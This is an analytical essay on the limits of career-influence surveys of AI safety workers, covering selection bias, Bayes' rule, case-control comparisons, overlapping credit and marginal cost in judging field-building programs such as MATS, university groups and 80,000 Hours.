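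Rose gives two reasons to doubt these answers. Respondents may want to look like ideal effective altruists who would have been sympathetic at any age. They may also misremember their younger selves as having thought more like they do now, which is the mistake Goethals and Reckman's students made. Rose allowed for both biases, without saying by how much, and still felt the answers were a meaningful reason to think better of high-school outreach. The biases would have to be strong to explain the whole result, since so few people wished for a later introduction, and some gave concrete reasons, such as the choice of a degree, that don't depend on remembering what they believed at 15.

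A bigger problem is that most respondents were guessing about an experience they never had. According to Rose, only 9% had heard of the ideas by the age of 16. The survey also included only people who had stayed, so it missed anyone who was put off the ideas for good at 15 and might have said that was too young.

The idea already had support inside the funder. Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, argued that people had given up on such outreach too easily, and credited many of his points to Open Philanthropy's Claire Zabel. As part of his evidence, he recalled that about two-thirds of the people at a small workshop for fairly new longtermists had heard of effective altruism before they were 18. Most others he had asked wished they had. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that the workshop didn't seem representative. Among the most engaged respondents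 to the EA Survey, the median age for first hearing of effective altruism was 22.

The replies also compare the engagement of people who got involved at different ages, which is a better test than asking people what they wish had happened. In the 2019 EA Survey, engagement was highest among those who first got involved at 20. People who started at 18 or 19 were about as engaged as those who started at 21, and people who started at 17 were about as engaged as those who started at 22 or 23. Those who started at 15 or 16 were somewhat less engaged, though there were too few of them to be sure. Todd had first said that people who joined at 18 were no more engaged than people who joined at 40, but Rose found the mistake, and Todd counted the correction in favor of reaching people young.

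These figures give no evidence that starting at 16 is better than starting at 20, though they don't show that it is worse, since people who start at 16 may differ in other ways and engagement isn't the same as doing valuable work. They suggest that the four-year gap between when respondents wish they had started and when they did matters less than respondents think.

In a comment on the same post, Peter Hurford said he first heard of effective altruism halfway through college and felt caught off guard, but even with full hindsight he wasn't sure what he would have done differently if he had heard of it in high school. He also warned that good students try to please adults, and might endorse the ideas enthusiastically without holding them very strongly.

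People who did hear about the ideas early can at least speak from experience. One commenter had attended the summer program ESPR at 17 and thought it had significantly increased the good they could expect to do, but knew others who had had pretty negative experiences there. For *Interviews with former EA teens*, the interviewer put people who had been effective altruists in high school into a group chat and asked whether it had been good for them. One, Laura, found the ideas through a podcast at 16 and said they gave her a moral structure while she was working out who she wanted to be. A survey about career impact would probably miss that benefit. But people who are still involved in effective altruism are the easiest to recruit for a group chat like this.

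### Programs that might have helped

In a later question, respondents could choose any of nine described kinds of program that would have been very useful to them personally, meaning it would have substantially increased their expected lifetime impact. The options included structured courses, summer programs for high school and university students, online content for young people, social events, mentors, early financial support, help with new projects, and coaching. Respondents could also add their own or choose none. 64% of respondents answered the question, which was optional.

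Respondents had to imagine each program running "reasonably-but-not-implausibly well". This was sensible, since a terrible mentor wouldn't help anyone, but each respondent had to decide what "reasonably" meant. For mentoring, one might picture a monthly call with a stranger, and another a weekly conversation with the best researcher she knows. The question also left out what each program would replace. A student who spends the summer at a camp for effective altruists can't spend it working in a laboratory, which might have helped her more.

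The high school option described a summer program to deepen the interest of teenagers who were *already* somewhat engaged with the ideas. Most respondents first heard of these ideas after leaving school, so they wouldn't have been candidates at that age. If they ticked the box, they were imagining both an earlier introduction and a good program to follow it. The online content option was explicitly meant to reach people sooner, so its results would be more useful to a funder who wanted to act on respondents' wish to have heard of the ideas at 16.

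## What the results can say about a program's value

Even if everyone who works on AI safety took a survey and answered accurately, a funder would learn exactly what share of workers each program had influenced, but not which programs to pay for. That also depends on how many people each program reached, what it cost, and what those people would have done without it.

### Counting from the workers and counting from the participants

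In a hypothetical field of 200 workers, 20 credit Program A, an online course that has reached 1,000 people, and 10 credit Program B, a residential workshop that has reached 50. In a survey of all the workers, 10% would credit A and 5% would credit B. But 20% of B's participants became workers who credit it, ten times A's rate of 2%.

Bayes' rule connects the two kinds of percentage:

P(enters the field | took part) = P(took part | entered the field) × P(enters the field) ÷ P(took part)

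A survey of workers estimates only the first term on the right, the share of workers who took part. The funder also needs the base rate (the share of potential entrants who enter) and the share of potential entrants the program reached. Suppose there are 100,000 potential entrants, and the only workers who took part in either program are those who credit it. The base rate is then 0.2%. A reached 1% of potential entrants, so its participants had a 0.10 × 0.002 ÷ 0.01 = 2% chance of entering. B reached 0.05%, so its participants had a 0.05 × 0.002 ÷ 0.0005 = 20% chance. The 100,000 is a guess, but it cancels out, so it doesn't affect the results.

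Even if a very high share of workers encountered a program, that may not be evidence of its value. If 90% of workers had heard a certain podcast, and so had 90% of potential entrants, listeners would be no more likely than non-listeners to enter the field.

The rule applies to exposure, meaning who took part in a program, but the surveys mostly report which programs workers credit. If another 10 workers had taken A's course without crediting it, 3% of its participants would have entered the field. Open Philanthropy's 2020 ratings contain some information on exposure, but only for respondents. The rule also requires data on exposure among people who never entered the field.

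Programs' own records can supply part of what these surveys lack. BlueDot's figures imply that about 14% of the people it has reached now work full time in AI safety. A survey of workers can't produce such a percentage, though the 14% includes people who would have found such a job without the course.

B's lead over A is too large to be luck, since the 95% intervals are about 1.3% to 3.1% for A and 11% to 33% for B. But admissions could still explain the lead, because if B chose its 50 participants from 500 applicants, it may have picked people who were already on their way into the field.

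Accounting for money and staff time can reverse the order again. Suppose A cost $50 per participant and took 2,000 hours of staff time, while B cost $10,000 per participant and took 500 hours.

| Measure | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who credit it | 20 | 10 | A |
| Share of participants who became workers and credit it | 2% | 20% | B |
| Cost per worker who credits it | $2,500 | $50,000 | A |
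| Staff hours per worker who credits it | 100 | 50 | B |

B would do better than A on cost only if a place on B cost less than ten times as much as a place on A. Which row matters most depends on what the funder is short of. In 2022, Claire Zabel wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that her team had come to care more about saving the time of people in the movement than saving money. She expected scholarships to achieve less per dollar than 80,000 Hours' advisers, but possibly more per hour, because a scholarship needs little staff time.

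### The people a survey of workers never reaches

A survey of AI safety workers selects on the outcome, because it includes only people who entered the field. It leaves out people who took part in a program and then left, people the program put off, and people who were never interested.

Surveys of AI safety workers miss people whom a program put off entering the field, so the results can hide a program's harm. Suppose 100 students attend a workshop, and 30 of them would have entered the field anyway. The workshop persuades 10 of the other 70 to enter but puts off 15 of the 30, so 25 enter, five fewer than without the workshop. A survey of those 25 would find 10 people who truthfully credit the workshop and none of the 15 it put off.

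Comparing workers with one another doesn't solve this, and it can create patterns that don't exist outside the sample. Suppose half of 1,000 students already worry about AI, and a course admits half of the worried students and half of the others at random. Everyone who was worried or took the course later enters the field. Half of the 500 workers who took the course were worried beforehand, compared with all 250 who didn't take it. A researcher who surveyed only workers would conclude that the course attracts people with less prior concern about AI, even though it admitted worried and unworried students at the same rate.

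### Comparing workers with people who never entered

Epidemiologists face a similar problem with rare diseases. If they followed 10,000 healthy people for ten years, they might see only a handful of cases. So they often start with people who have the disease, find comparable people who don't, and ask both groups about their past. These case-control studies helped link smoking to lung cancer around 1950.

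A study could compare 200 AI safety workers with 200 similar people who never entered the field. Suppose 40% of the workers had attended a certain program, but only 10% of the others had.

| | Attended | Didn't attend |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 80 | 120 |
| Comparable non-entrants | 20 | 180 |

The odds of having attended are 80 to 120 (0.667) for a worker and 20 to 180 (0.111) for a non-entrant. The odds ratio is therefore 6, with a 95% interval from about 3.5 to 10.3.

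Researchers choose how many non-entrants to include, so the table can't show what share of attendees enter the field. They use the odds ratio because it doesn't depend on that choice. Interviewing twice as many non-entrants would double both non-entrant counts, 20 and 180, and leave the ratio at 6. When few people enter the field, the odds ratio is also close to the ratio of the two groups' chances of entering. If 0.2% of people who didn't attend enter the field, an odds ratio of 6 means that about 1.2% of attendees do.

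If the program caused the whole difference, about five-sixths of the workers who attended would owe their entry to it, or a third of all workers. But the same numbers could come from a program that had no effect on entry. Suppose 80% of the workers and 20% of the non-entrants were keen on AI safety before they could have attended, and that half of the keen people in each group attended and nobody else did. Then 40% of the workers and 10% of the non-entrants attended, as in the table. Among keen people, 80 of 160 workers and 20 of 40 non-entrants attended, so the odds ratio is 1.

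The quality of the comparison therefore depends on the choice of non-entrants. A researcher could survey the workers' former classmates, but people who applied to the program and narrowly missed a place would be better, because they were also interested enough to apply. Matching people on how interested they are now would be a mistake, because if the program works by making people interested, matching would remove the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

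An oversubscribed program could get even better evidence by drawing lots among its borderline applicants and following both groups for several years, because the two groups would, on average, start out equally keen. But if 5% of those who lost the draw and 10% of those who won later entered the field, a study would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than most workshops admit.

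The EA Survey comes closest to having a comparison group, because it asks the same questions of people who work on AI and people who don't. But nearly everyone who takes it has already joined effective altruism, so it can't show what a program does for people outside the movement.

### Why credit doesn't add up

Adding together the effects of several programs can overstate their combined effect, even if each estimate is perfect. A physicist might enter the field because a friend at a student group told her about it, a course taught her the basics, and a grant let her quit her job. If any one of these had been missing, she would have stayed in physics. The group, the course and the grant can each be truthfully credited with adding one worker, so adding their effects together would count her three times.

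Crediting each program with every worker who needed it makes the programs look cheaper than they are when workers needed more than one. If 100 people each needed the same three programs, and each program cost $1 million, each could report a cost of $10,000 per worker, even though the three together cost $30,000 per worker. A funder who could already count on the first two would be right to use the lower figure for the third, but a funder who pays for all three would be wrong to use it for each of them.

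Credit can also add up to less than the programs' combined effect. If either of two student groups would have been enough to recruit someone, closing one would have changed nothing, so neither made a difference alone, even though closing both would have lost the field a worker.

Open Philanthropy's 2020 shares avoid part of this problem because they add up to 100%. Another method is to divide credit for each worker equally among the influences she needed, so each of the physicist's three would get a third. Both methods keep the total credit from exceeding the number of workers, but neither shows what a funder would lose by cutting one program. Cutting any one of the physicist's three influences would lose a whole worker, while cutting one of the two student groups would lose none.

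Influences overlap a great deal. In its 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours found that 59% of respondents said CEA had also influenced their career plans. When it asked which resource had influenced them most, 61% named 80,000 Hours and 7% named CEA. The respondents were 80,000 Hours' own users, so this comparison favors 80,000 Hours. If both organizations counted everyone they had influenced, more than half of the people in this survey would appear in both totals.

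Asya's headline figure for 2023 is that 60% of respondents named at least one program her team was funding. Someone who named three funded programs counts only once, so the figure is suitable for judging the team's grants as a whole but of little use for choosing among them.

### Past averages and the next dollar

A survey describes what a program did with all the money it has already spent, but a funder wants to know what it would do with more. If a program's first $1 million brought 50 people into the field and its second brought 10, it spent about $33,000 per person on average, but the last 10 cost $100,000 each, and the next may cost more. Additional people can also cost less than the average. For example, a course that has already paid for its curriculum may be able to teach another hundred people very cheaply.

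Zabel expected the returns from further recruiting to diminish somewhat in the parts of the English-speaking West where recruiters were already most active, and less elsewhere. Her team's spending has also grown, from about $17 million committed in 2019 to $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. By 2025 the capacity-building team was giving away more than $150 million a year. The 2020 survey mostly captured effects from 2015 to 2018, when much less money was available, so its results would be a poor guide to what the next million dollars would achieve, even if every program still worked the same way.

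She also thought that the best tenth of the grants good enough to fund did at least ten times as much per dollar as the worst tenth. This is compatible with the fairly even spread of credit in the 2020 survey, since Open Philanthropy didn't adjust credit for cost. Two programs with equal scores could differ tenfold in value for money because one spent ten times as much.

The gap between the average project's effect and the next project's is probably widest for writing. Yudkowsky's work was the fourth most credited influence in 2023, but a funder can't pay for it to be written again. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya warns that a few pieces of content get most of the attention, so most people who produce it shouldn't expect to reach many readers. In her experience, programs and events can have a sizable effect without being exceptionally good. If she is right, a new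 workshop will resemble past workshops much more closely than a new blog will resemble the Sequences, even if past workshops and the Sequences scored equally in a survey.

The value of one more worker can also change, and a survey of people who entered the field years ago can't settle which way it is moving. Commenters on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* disagreed about this. One guessed that perhaps half of the people who seriously start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Another expected much more money to reach the field soon, partly from donors at Anthropic, which would make capable people scarcer than money. A third had often seen people, including some university students, begin useful work within a year of getting involved, and so thought most programs would still have time to produce results even if powerful AI arrives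 soon.

### From the surveys to the case for funding

Asya makes the fullest argument that the surveys support more funding and staff for field-building, which she calls "massively underrated". In the surveys and her interviews, many people doing important work credit deliberate efforts to bring them into the field. This persuades her that such efforts can reliably change people's careers, despite her initial worry that careers might depend on too many accidents for that.

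The surveys are evidence that careers aren't all accident. In 2023, 82 people named university groups without seeing a list, and answers would be more scattered if careers were pure chance. But people could also name the same few programs because everyone in the field has spent time in them. Detailed histories help separate these explanations. For example, Max Nadeau's route to Redwood is hard to explain without the retreat he attended. A few such cases show that programs can change careers, but not how often they do.

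Asya compares spending a little time on direct work with using that time to persuade an equally talented friend to do direct work for life. If the friend agrees, you have almost doubled your impact. She calls this the naive version of the argument, and says it depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade people.

Suppose you give up one year of a 40-year career to recruit a friend, the attempt has a 10% chance of success, and a friend who says yes had a 50% chance of entering the field anyway. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 years of work, twice what you gave up. You would break even with a 5% chance of success. So someone can accept most of the doubts about self-reports and still think field-building is worthwhile. But a survey of workers can't estimate the chance of success, because it leaves out the friends who said no.

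The calculation also leaves out the good the friend would have done in another career. One commenter asked why someone with ten years' experience in public health or feeding the homeless should move to AI safety, and said they had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to do so whatever their skills. Another replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds now do exceptional work on AI risk. If the friend would otherwise have done half as much good in public health as in AI safety, the expected gain in the example falls from two years to one, which only equals the year spent recruiting.

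The surveys also don't show whether the programs were worth their cost. Published figures allow a very rough calculation. About 197 respondents to the 2023 survey named a program that Open Philanthropy was funding. From 2019 to 2021, Zabel's team committed about $103 million, or roughly $520,000 per person. If only a quarter of those people would otherwise have done something less valuable, the figure is $2.1 million for each of that quarter. For comparison, one of the tests for recommending someone in 2020 was whether an adviser would give up a $150,000 donation elsewhere to keep that person in the field.

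That makes the grants look expensive, but $150,000 was a minimum, and the survey surely missed many people the grants helped. If it reached one in twenty of those people, the cost falls to about $105,000 per person. Some of the money also supported people already in the field, and other donors paid for some of the same programs. The conclusion depends mostly on how many people the grants affected in total, and the surveys weren't designed to count them.

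Asya also thinks that many of the people who only narrowly get hired by larger AI safety organizations could found or help start a top field-building organization, and would do more good that way. She says she has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work and relies on her own intuitions and those of colleagues. In 2021, when she was dividing her time between technical grants and capacity-building, she came to think that the capacity-building team was having several times as much impact as the technical team, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the opportunities in technical work are much better than they were then.

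The people she asked for comment agreed that field-building is valuable, but not all of them made as strong a claim as she did. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said he didn't know how many of those hires would be capable of founding such an organization. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt thought people doing direct work should spend more of their time on field-building, since the two support each other. Zabel had argued in 2022 that good direct work itself attracts people, because it gives them problems to work on and shows that progress is possible. FHI and OpenAI were among the most credited influences in 2020, which fits this view. If research organizations also draw people into the field, a survey in which people credit field-building doesn't show that a researcher should leave her job to do it.

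### When influence does harm

A program can change many careers and still leave the world worse off. In an appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya says this could happen if a program misrepresents important ideas to a wide audience, alienates people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or gives power to people who make the field worse. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as an example of serious harm. Her best guess is that the work of groups focused on catastrophic risk has still been very positive overall, though she says she won't go through most of the arguments against this.

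The surveys don't assess that whole body of work, so her judgment depends on her own assessment of it. If a program had helped someone who later committed a huge fraud, a survey that reached him early enough would have recorded that help as a success.

Commenters objected most forcefully that people who enter through AI safety programs may end up making AI systems more powerful, which could bring the dangers closer. One defender of MATS answered with invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on AI capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and MATS adds 500 to each, the ratio of capabilities workers to safety workers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. That is an improvement if the ratio is what matters, but not if the 500 additional capabilities workers matter more because they speed up the arrival of dangerous systems.

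The actual figures for MATS are much better than an even split. The same commenter cited an analysis of its alumni in which 49% were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI systems, 29% were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4% were working or interning on capabilities. Someone from MATS later gave a less favorable ratio: eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities. Even then, the program would do net harm only if the average capabilities hire did more than eight times as much harm as the average safety hire did good. The MATS commenter thought that unlikely, guessing that a program would break even if it added a hundred capabilities researchers, or perhaps ten, for each safety researcher.

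Another commenter doubted that the two kinds of work separate so neatly. Methods that make today's systems behave well also make them more useful, and may speed up progress without solving the harder problem of controlling much more capable systems. On that view, some of the alumni counted under safety should be counted in the other category.

Readers can also learn little from averages about the few people who matter most. One critic argued that efforts to build up the community concerned about existential risk led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The critic wrote that if those companies count, field-building has probably been strongly net negative. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who blames field-building for the companies must also credit it with a group of people who had long worried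 about AI and whom others now consult. Another reply was that without that movement, the world would have faced the same risks a little later and much less prepared.

This disagreement is about how AI would have developed without the movement, and surveys of career influences provide no evidence about that. But it affects how to read the 2020 results, in which OpenAI ranked near the top on two of the weighted measures. A reader who thinks some of the heavily weighted careers do harm should count the credit given by people in those careers against the programs they named, and could reach a very different ranking from the same answers.

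Habryka also thought that one can often predict which field-building will do good. His rough test was whether it mostly puts people where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power themselves, or where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. A survey could use this test by reporting where the people who credit each influence now work, but neither of Open Philanthropy's published sets of results does so.

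### What the answers are good for

The surveys are well suited to finding influences that nobody had thought of. It doesn't matter here that they reach only workers, because a funder needs just a few of them to mention something unexpected. The open questions in 2020 turned up nothing bigger than *Wait But Why*. This is useful to know because respondents would have had several chances to name an unfamiliar website if it had brought in a fifth of them.

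The surveys can also rule out an extreme concentration of credit. If nearly everyone had entered the field through one program, most respondents should have named it, but in 2023 only 25% gave the most common answer. The scale used in 2020 limited how uneven the scores could be, but the 2023 result doesn't depend on that scale. It also doesn't show whether a few people account for most of the field's achievements, or whether those few share an influence that hardly anyone else had.

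The results may be most useful for deciding what to study next. University groups are a good candidate because respondents named them most often without prompting, they cost money every year, and many universities don't have one. A case-control study would also be feasible, since the groups have membership lists and members could be compared with classmates who never joined. A famous book might score just as well, but there would be less reason to study it because no pending grant depends on the answer. Small programs with a few very strong stories, such as the Berkeley workshops, would also be worth following up because they are too small to show up in a survey.

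### How funders and programs have used the evidence

Rose published the 2020 results without announcing any change in grantmaking policy, and described them as one of many types of evidence the funder considers. In an update the following year, Zabel cited research, apparently including this survey, in which enough people in promising jobs said that projects her team funded had helped them significantly, even without being prompted with the projects' names. She took this as a sign that past grants were mostly recruiting promising people at reasonable rates.

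The finding contributed to a large shift in the team's time from evaluating grants to creating new ones, such as scholarships and funding for university courses. Zabel's other reasons were that she had come to know the grantees well, she learned much less from the fifth evaluation of an organization than from the first, and more money had become available. If nearly every proposal was going to pass, evaluating proposals more thoroughly would rarely change the decision.

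That reasoning makes sense for deciding whether to fund a program, but it is weaker for deciding how much to give. If the best grants did ten times as much per dollar as the worst, finding out which were which could have been very valuable, provided the best programs could use more money. Zabel worried that her team would favor grants with impressive numbers, and said she would be much more pessimistic about its work if the community didn't show early signs of faster growth within a year or two. Growth is a useful check because it doesn't depend on people's accounts of their own careers.

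Programs also cite survey results. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) listed its strong showing in the 2024 EA Survey among its main points. It also reported that its marketing team cut spending on paid online advertisements and YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of their impact. A high score in a survey of the whole movement couldn't have shown whether those advertisements were worth the money.

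Another of the funder's programs has judged grants by a measure closer to the one that programs A and B needed. Coefficient Giving reports that when it funded career advice and fellowships in countries including Sweden, France and Poland, it considered how many moves into high-impact careers each grant could bring about for its cost. This measure includes cost, but it still requires an estimate of how many of those people would have moved anyway.
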